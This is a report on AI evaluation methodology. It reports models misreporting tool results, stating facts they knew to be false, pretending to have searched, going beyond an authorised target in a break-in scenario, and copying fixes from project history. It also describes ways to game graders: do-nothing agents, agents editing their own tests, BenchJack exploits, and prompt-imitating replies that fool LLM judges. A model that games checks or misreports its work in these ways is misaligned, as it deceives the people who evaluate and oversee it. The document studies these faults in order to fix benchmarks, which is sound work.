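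Because the users' messages are real, they give the new model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

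### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. They first tested whether each method could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations gave the right direction 12 times (92%) and hard prompts 7 times (54%).

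Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong. Without these cases, replayed conversations gave correct predictions 9 times out of 10 and hard prompts 7 times out of 10. The misses are still a weakness of the hard prompts, but the gap between the two methods is less general than the percentages suggest.

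Forecasting the actual rates is harder. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it knew to be made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
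| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that misreporting of tool results would triple, which no extrapolation from GPT-5.2's rate could have done. But its predicted rate was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

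Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better than that assumption. They were closer for 11 of the 20, but their average loss, which penalises forecasts that made the observed counts improbable, was not lower (p = 0.66). They did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and worse on 6 of the 9 that were more stable. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to trust a forecast, because they don't know before release which rates will change.

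Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This test is less demanding than it seems because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the study give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast instead.

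The largest errors came mostly from imperfect replay. When the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, the rates still differed from those in actual use, even with the same model and user messages. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose because the replay software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed that difference. The forecasts still need to be tested on later releases to see whether they then beat the assumption of no change.

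Agent sessions are harder to replay because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model made up the tool results. When GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated continuations, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. An outside auditor has few of these resources, which helps explain why Petri's invented workplaces are easier to recognise as simulations.

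### A version with public data

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to publication. For each of three models, they replayed 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecast rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, against 50% for guessing.

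Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. For misbehaviour that involves deception, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So public data can give an outsider a rough idea of which problems are common. But all three models came from OpenAI, and WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so the forecasts might be worse for another company's models.

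### Common failures and rare ones

The overall rate of a failure depends on how often each situation s arises and how often the model fails in it:

failure rate = Σ P(s) · P(failure | s)

A random sample of real conversations estimates the whole sum without anyone having to list the situations. It works well for failures that happen a few times in every 100,000 replies, but a random sample contains few examples of anything much rarer. The chance that a failure with probability p appears at least once in n conversations is

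1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has a 10% chance of containing it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations, and the grader would then have to notice the bad reply among them.

A contrived scenario puts the model into a rare situation s and estimates P(failure | s). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test based on the incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

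The 48% doesn't measure how often this would happen to customers. If the situation arose once in 10 million conversations, a 48% failure rate would mean one failure in about 21 million conversations. That could still be unacceptable if the failure were a break-in, but it would rarely show up in a replay of ordinary traffic. The 0% can also mislead, because a model can score 0% by recognising that the scenario is a test. Even without that problem, no failures in n independent trials only rules out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 3%.

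Williams and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers deliberately oversample risky types of real conversation and then correct for it. If a type makes up 0.1% of real use but 10% of the sample, each failure found in it is given a weight of one hundredth. Developers can then find rare failures with a smaller sample and still estimate their overall rate, provided that old conversations contain the relevant situations. They can't if a new model has tools or permissions that no earlier model had. To test for the dangers these create, a developer has to invent scenarios before release and accept that the model may recognise them as tests.

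## Audits of questions, answer keys and graders

Even fresh, realistic tasks produce a wrong score if the question leaves something out, the grader accepts bad work or the answer key is wrong, as it sometimes was in Humanity's Last Exam. These faults are harder to notice when the grader is a program that runs tests on code, because nobody has to read the answers. In 2026, two audits led OpenAI to give up two of the most widely used programming benchmarks within five months.

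### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see:

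- tests that fail on the old code and pass once the code does what the issue asks
- tests that passed before and should still pass, which catch damage to other features

A model solves a task only if its fix passes every test. The developers' fix, known as the gold patch, passes by definition, but the model's fix doesn't have to resemble it.

This kind of grading is cheap and needs no judge, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to recognise every valid one. In 2024, OpenAI tried to filter out the resulting problems by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

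### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. It examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

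| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types written in the code. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by name. A correct fix that uses a different name, or doesn't need the function, fails before any test runs.

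One wide test comes from the mathematics library sympy, whose developers fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct work are concentrated among such tasks, just as adversarial filtering concentrates wrong answer keys, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The audit supports the claim that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Since o3 reliably passed the other 362 tasks, few of their tests can be rejecting correct fixes unless o3 remembered what the tests required, but they could still be accepting wrong fixes.

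Other studies have looked for the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong solutions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. Stricter tests changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. In the original SWE-bench, the text of the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of the successful fixes, according to a 2024 study cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026).

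### Probing for memorised fixes

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new "edit_only" parameter, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

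OpenAI suspected contamination, and had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different ways to make the other model recall details of the task.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained.
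4. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. In the clearest case, Gemini reproduced the wording of a Django task and its exact fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2's case is less clear because it had been told that a function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and a good programmer could guess much of the fix from that.

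OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores. GPT-5 also had the answers and could have led the other models towards them, which is why the second judge was necessary. A model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of questioning may not use it when solving the task. OpenAI says it also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because they had information needed to pass the underspecified tests.

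Later probes address some of these weaknesses. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each issue into hints and revealed them from broadest to most specific, without showing the model any code. A model that names the right file after one vague hint has probably seen the task before, while one that needs every hint may have worked it out. A control group also helps. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a study in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% on outside material. The 53% is a measure of how well models can guess, so the evidence of memory is the gap between the two figures.

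Another approach is to compare the code a model writes with the reference. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which agents build whole programs from a specification, cuts both versions into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words or symbols) and calculates

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G is the collection of runs in the model's code and R the collection in the reference code. A value of 1 means that every run in the model's code also occurs in the reference. Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. Since all of them worked from the same specifications, it is hard to explain the difference without memorisation.

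Low overlap with the gold patch proves less, because a model could remember which file to change and still write the fix in its own way. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), where experts rewrite the task descriptions, Opus 4.7's fixes scored 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures of similarity to the gold patch. A copied fix would score close to 1. *SWE Atlas* treats this as a sign that models can't solve its tasks just by reciting the gold patch, not as proof that they never saw it.

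Two methods of detecting contamination don't require the reference answer. *Cross-Context Verification* has a model solve the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered solution varies less than one worked out afresh. But solutions to an easy problem with one obvious fix would also vary little. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, show a model a few items from a dataset before testing it on other items from the same dataset. This usually makes the model more confident on unfamiliar datasets, but can make it less confident on those it was trained on. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

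### Canary strings

Designers can also prepare for leaks by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in a benchmark's files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, in 2022. A canary string works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the items copy the string too. By 2024, users had got some leading models to recite BIG-bench's string, but those models may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark that contained none of the items.

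*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, specifies how its maintainers would recognise their string in a model's output, even with a few errors. They calculate

similarity = 1 − d/L

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other and L is the length of the longer one. Two wrong characters out of 28 give 0.93. The threshold has to be well above 0.79, because 22 of the 28 characters only spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", which a model could guess.

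The same string appears in the public files and in every unpublished item. If a model reproduces it, the unpublished items may have leaked, or the model may have trained on the public files. A separate string for the unpublished items would make it easier to tell which had happened.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI. Its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on a second audit, which worked as follows:

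1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Coding agents with access to each project's code investigated the flagged tasks several times. A researcher then made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

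OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a popular AI coding benchmark were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, some checked requirements that the instructions left out, and some let incomplete fixes pass. Some instructions were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

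Unlike the 59.4% from February, these percentages refer to the whole public benchmark. They count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they exclude any faults the filter overlooked. However, the engineers saw only flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged ones would have shown how often the engineers also called ordinary tasks broken.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, because the tests were too lenient, it guessed the missing requirement or it remembered the fix. Simply adding or subtracting 30% therefore can't correct a score on Pro.

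Datacurve, the company behind a rival test called DeepSWE, had measured both kinds of grading error two months earlier. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had a language model judge every fix, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests.

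If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of correct fixes and accepts a share a of wrong ones, its measured pass rate is

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

With Datacurve's figures for Pro, a model that truly solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, and one that solves 70% would score 56%. The grader's errors multiply every difference between models by 1 − r − a, or about 0.68, which makes the models harder to separate. By this formula a perfect model would score only 76%, which is below the best models' actual scores. The error rates, estimated from 30 tasks, therefore can't hold exactly for every model.

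### When a competitor audits the test

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it audited. When it gave up SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. There was more reason for suspicion in July, because Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had just replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The switch raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* adds that the audit came out in the same week as GPT-5.6 Sol.

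Scale AI isn't neutral either. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, when OpenAI was already ending its work with the company. But hostility to Scale is a poor explanation for the audit, because OpenAI recommended Scale's test eight months after Meta's investment.

The findings are fairly credible. Both audits embarrassed OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified and endorsed Pro. Datacurve's figures are consistent with them, although the company has a product to promote. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied the solution from a project's history.

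Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the rankings without the broken tasks and see whether the change favours OpenAI. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail with review results, unstated test requirements, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a private programming test without explaining what the test contained.

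Some developers already report part of this. Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before releasing Opus 4.7 and, according to *SWE Atlas*, left the flagged problems out of its headline figures.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

SWE-bench's tests mostly fail good work. Other graders pass an agent that has done no work at all. Zhu and colleagues explain both errors with two conditions:

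has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the grader

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 checks, which cover task validity, outcome validity and how a benchmark reports its results. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that an agent passes if and only if it completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every standard for reporting.

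| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the request is impossible | 38 points for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can change the tests that grade it | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs miss unusual cases | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed after the release | 28 points too low |

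τ-bench simulates a customer service desk. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end, which is also true if the agent never replied. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

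Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a certain command but didn't check whether the command had taken effect, which had raised scores by 32.5 points. The team found a second shortcut after noticing that the agents' success on another type of attack was suspiciously constant. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

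### Attacking a benchmark before models do

Working through a checklist by hand for every new benchmark and version takes time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search for flaws with a tool called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark grades its tasks, look for eight kinds of flaw, and then build a stand-in for the model under test that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The stand-in must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to the model.

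BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from a few basic design errors. Most often, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on something the agent could change.

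This doesn't mean the published scores on these benchmarks are false. BenchJack could study each benchmark's code before attacking it, and Wang and colleagues say they haven't shown that leading models use such exploits in normal runs. But some models do take simpler shortcuts. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' later history.

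### Which repairs held

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly every repair stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found a new one when it attacked again. The table gives results for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after one repair |
|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) |
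| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) |

The best predictor of whether a repair worked was whether the agent could still alter what the grader read. In the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the agent's code runs in an isolated environment without network access, and a program outside it interprets the test results. The repair to SWE-bench Verified mostly blocked particular kinds of file, and BenchJack found ways around it. In the repaired Pro, 171 of the 266 Python tasks remained exploitable, compared with none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

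The team then repeated attack and repair for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. However, a single repair had already worked best on these four benchmarks. The repairs were also tested with BenchJack, the tool they were designed to stop. Both attacker and repairer ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws, and a different tool or a human expert might still find exploits. A low exploit rate also doesn't show that the stricter grader still accepts all correct work.

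The two checklists largely agree on what a designer should do:

1. Run the grader in a separate environment and copy the agent's finished work into it.
2. Keep answers, tests and later versions of the code out of the agent's reach. For its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* removes all project history after the issue and blocks network access.
3. Give the agent only the permissions that the task requires, and never let the grader run the agent's answer as code.
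4. Run a do-nothing agent on every task and investigate any task that it passes.
5. Run a reference solution too, and investigate any task that it fails.
6. Attack the benchmark again after every repair.

A do-nothing agent tests whether a grader accepts bad work, and a reference solution tests whether it rejects correct work. A grader that rejects everything would pass the first check, and one that accepts everything would pass the second. Neither check would have caught the narrow test in pylint, because the reference solution contains the function that the test expects. To find such tests, a designer needs several correct solutions by different people or models. DeepSWE tries to avoid the problem with hand-written graders that, according to Epoch AI, check what a program does rather than how it is written. Its 113 tasks are also new, and their solutions never become part of the public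 projects.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' checklist to a test in which agents try to improve published scientific models. A pilot run revealed shortcuts in the original code. In the final version, the agent can't reach the test data, and a separate agent computes the score with the benchmark's standard evaluator. An auditing agent, whose judgements the designers had compared with those of people, also reads every run for signs of gaming. The designers say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

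### Model judges

Language models that act as judges can make simple mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the checklist project, describes a WebArena task in which the judge accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53, when the correct travel time was 63 minutes.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge could be deliberately fooled by a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request. Replies that praised themselves or told the judge to prefer them won less than 1% of comparisons. But a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions confused the judge about what it was comparing. With extra text found by an automated search added to that reply, the null model beat the best verified results of real models on all three benchmarks.

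| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| ArenaHard, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

Zheng and colleagues prepared the constant reply with public requests and assumed that they couldn't see the benchmarks' own, so keeping those secret wouldn't have helped. AlpacaEval adjusts for length to offset judges' preference for long answers, but because the constant reply was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

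The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the same text might not fool a current model, but the design error behind the attack has persisted. In 2026 Wang and colleagues found that WebArena inserted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking where it began or ended. Their fix limits the answer's length, puts markers around it, removes any imitation of those markers and requires the verdict in a fixed form. They also recommend having the judge assess specific claims or actions rather than a whole transcript, and checking its verdicts against simple rules where possible. A constant reply is also a useful control here, because any judge that rates it highly is faulty.

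These measures make a judge harder to manipulate but don't make it accurate. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask designers to measure how often a judge agrees with people and with itself. Once an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, the formula for grading errors also works in reverse:

s = (measured pass rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

If a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, a measured pass rate of 59% implies a true rate of 70%. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same on the model under test as on the answers used to check the judge. A model trained to score well with the judge will get more of its bad answers accepted, and the corrected rate will then overstate its ability. To catch this, people have to grade a sample of each new model's answers, including some that the judge accepted.

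## How long benchmarks stay useful

Even a benchmark with sound questions and a sound grader stops being useful for ranking models once the best ones all score near the top. HellaSwag took less than four years to reach that point, and several newer tests got there much sooner. The table compares the best score around each benchmark's launch with a later score near the ceiling or the human level.

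| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 88.4 (June 2019) | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (December 2024) | 61 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (March 2023) | 30 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 95.0% (September 2026) | 18 months |
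| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9% (September 2026) | under 6 months |

High scores alone don't show whether models gained the ability or adapted to the test. The other evidence on this varies a lot between benchmarks.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE averages a model's scores on nine English-language tasks, such as natural language inference and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Alex Wang and colleagues published it in 2018 to reward models that do well on many tasks. The language model BERT scored 80.5 that October, and XLNet scored 88.4 the following June, above the human score of 87.1. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman measured the human score using crowd workers with only brief training on each task, and called it a conservative estimate.

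Part of the rise came from a trick that worked only on the test. In one task, a model had to judge whether a given sentence answered a question. Several leading systems instead compared all the sentences paired with the same question and picked the most likely answer, which worked because only one was right. RoBERTa's developers used this method for their leaderboard entry and acknowledged that it made the task much easier. Shortcuts also helped. HANS showed that BERT's good score on MultiNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, depended heavily on word overlap.

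Still, much of the progress was real. In October 2019 Google began using BERT for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa did considerably better than BERT on HANS after the same kind of training, so the stronger model relied less on that shortcut.

SuperGLUE replaced most of GLUE's tasks but kept its format, a single average over several datasets. Its designers asked other researchers for proposals and chose tasks that people found easy and BERT found hard. They also banned systems from sharing information between test items, which ruled out the trick used on GLUE. People scored 89.8, about 18 points above the best model at launch. RoBERTa closed most of that gap within months, and models from Microsoft and Google passed the human score in January 2021. T5 also came close to the human score, but it still misread simple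 requests for help in TuringAdvice. The models had become much better at short, well-defined language tasks, but the comparison with people was weak evidence of how well they understood longer, messier text.

### MMLU

MMLU's questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would average 89.8%. GPT-4 came close to that estimate in March 2023.

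Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat the expert estimate on MMLU, with 90.0%. Gemini generated 32 worked answers to each question and gave the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With the usual method, in which a model sees five sample questions with their answers and then answers once, it scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4's 86.4%. By mid-2024 the best models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic scored 88.7%, 88.6% and 88.3%. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the test's 14,042 questions were too few to show which of the three models was best.

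Wrong answer keys partly explain why models' scores bunch together. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked thousands of MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. A model that made no mistakes might therefore score no more than about 94%.

There is also evidence of contamination. In a 2024 study led by Chunyuan Deng, researchers hid one wrong option in each question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option word for word 57% of the time. A wrong option is hard to work out from knowledge of the subject, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of the questions. This result doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. The experiment that gave every model the same practice showed that deliberate preparation for exam-style questions also raised scores.

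A study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that MMLU-Pro scores rose between mid-2024 and March 2025 mainly because developers used more computing power in training, not because they found better techniques. The researchers estimated the best accuracy that open models reach for a given amount of computing power in their initial training. The relation they found in models released by mid-2024 also held for releases up to March 2025. On hard mathematics problems, by contrast, the best attainable score for the same computing power kept improving. The MMLU-Pro result is what one would expect if the test measures knowledge, but a constant amount of contamination would produce the same pattern, and the study can't rule that out.

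### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The first 300 problems, in three tiers of difficulty, came out in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of them. Tier 4 added 50 harder problems in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of these, typically spending weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into one problem, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

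| Model | Date | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The figure in the first row comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) and equals 3 of the 48 unpublished problems. 量子位 puts the best score at launch at about 5%.

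The jump between the third and fourth rows is partly due to corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026, after a review by AI models and mathematicians, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If models could get no credit on those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro correctly answered about 60% of the sound problems (18 in total), not 38%. Some of the errors may have been minor, so the true figure is probably between the two.

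### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know it. The public learned of the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 original problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness. In a reply on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train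 models on the problems, but only verbally.

Suspicion grew in April 2025, when Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a different set of problems. Epoch AI added that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software. The gap therefore shows that the 25% score was a poor guide to the released model's performance, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

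A better test is to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI could see with its scores on problems OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | OpenAI had access | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had used the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the first column. It did better on them in the easier tiers but worse in Tier 4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage from access.

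Developers' access to problems can't explain the Tier 4 scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems that remain in the tier. Even if all seven removed problems came from the held-out set, at least 13 held-out problems remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to any of them.

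### Did models learn research mathematics?

A model can reach the correct final answer without doing the intended mathematics. According to 量子位, the first three Tier 4 solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it is a useful research skill, but not the one the problem was written to test.

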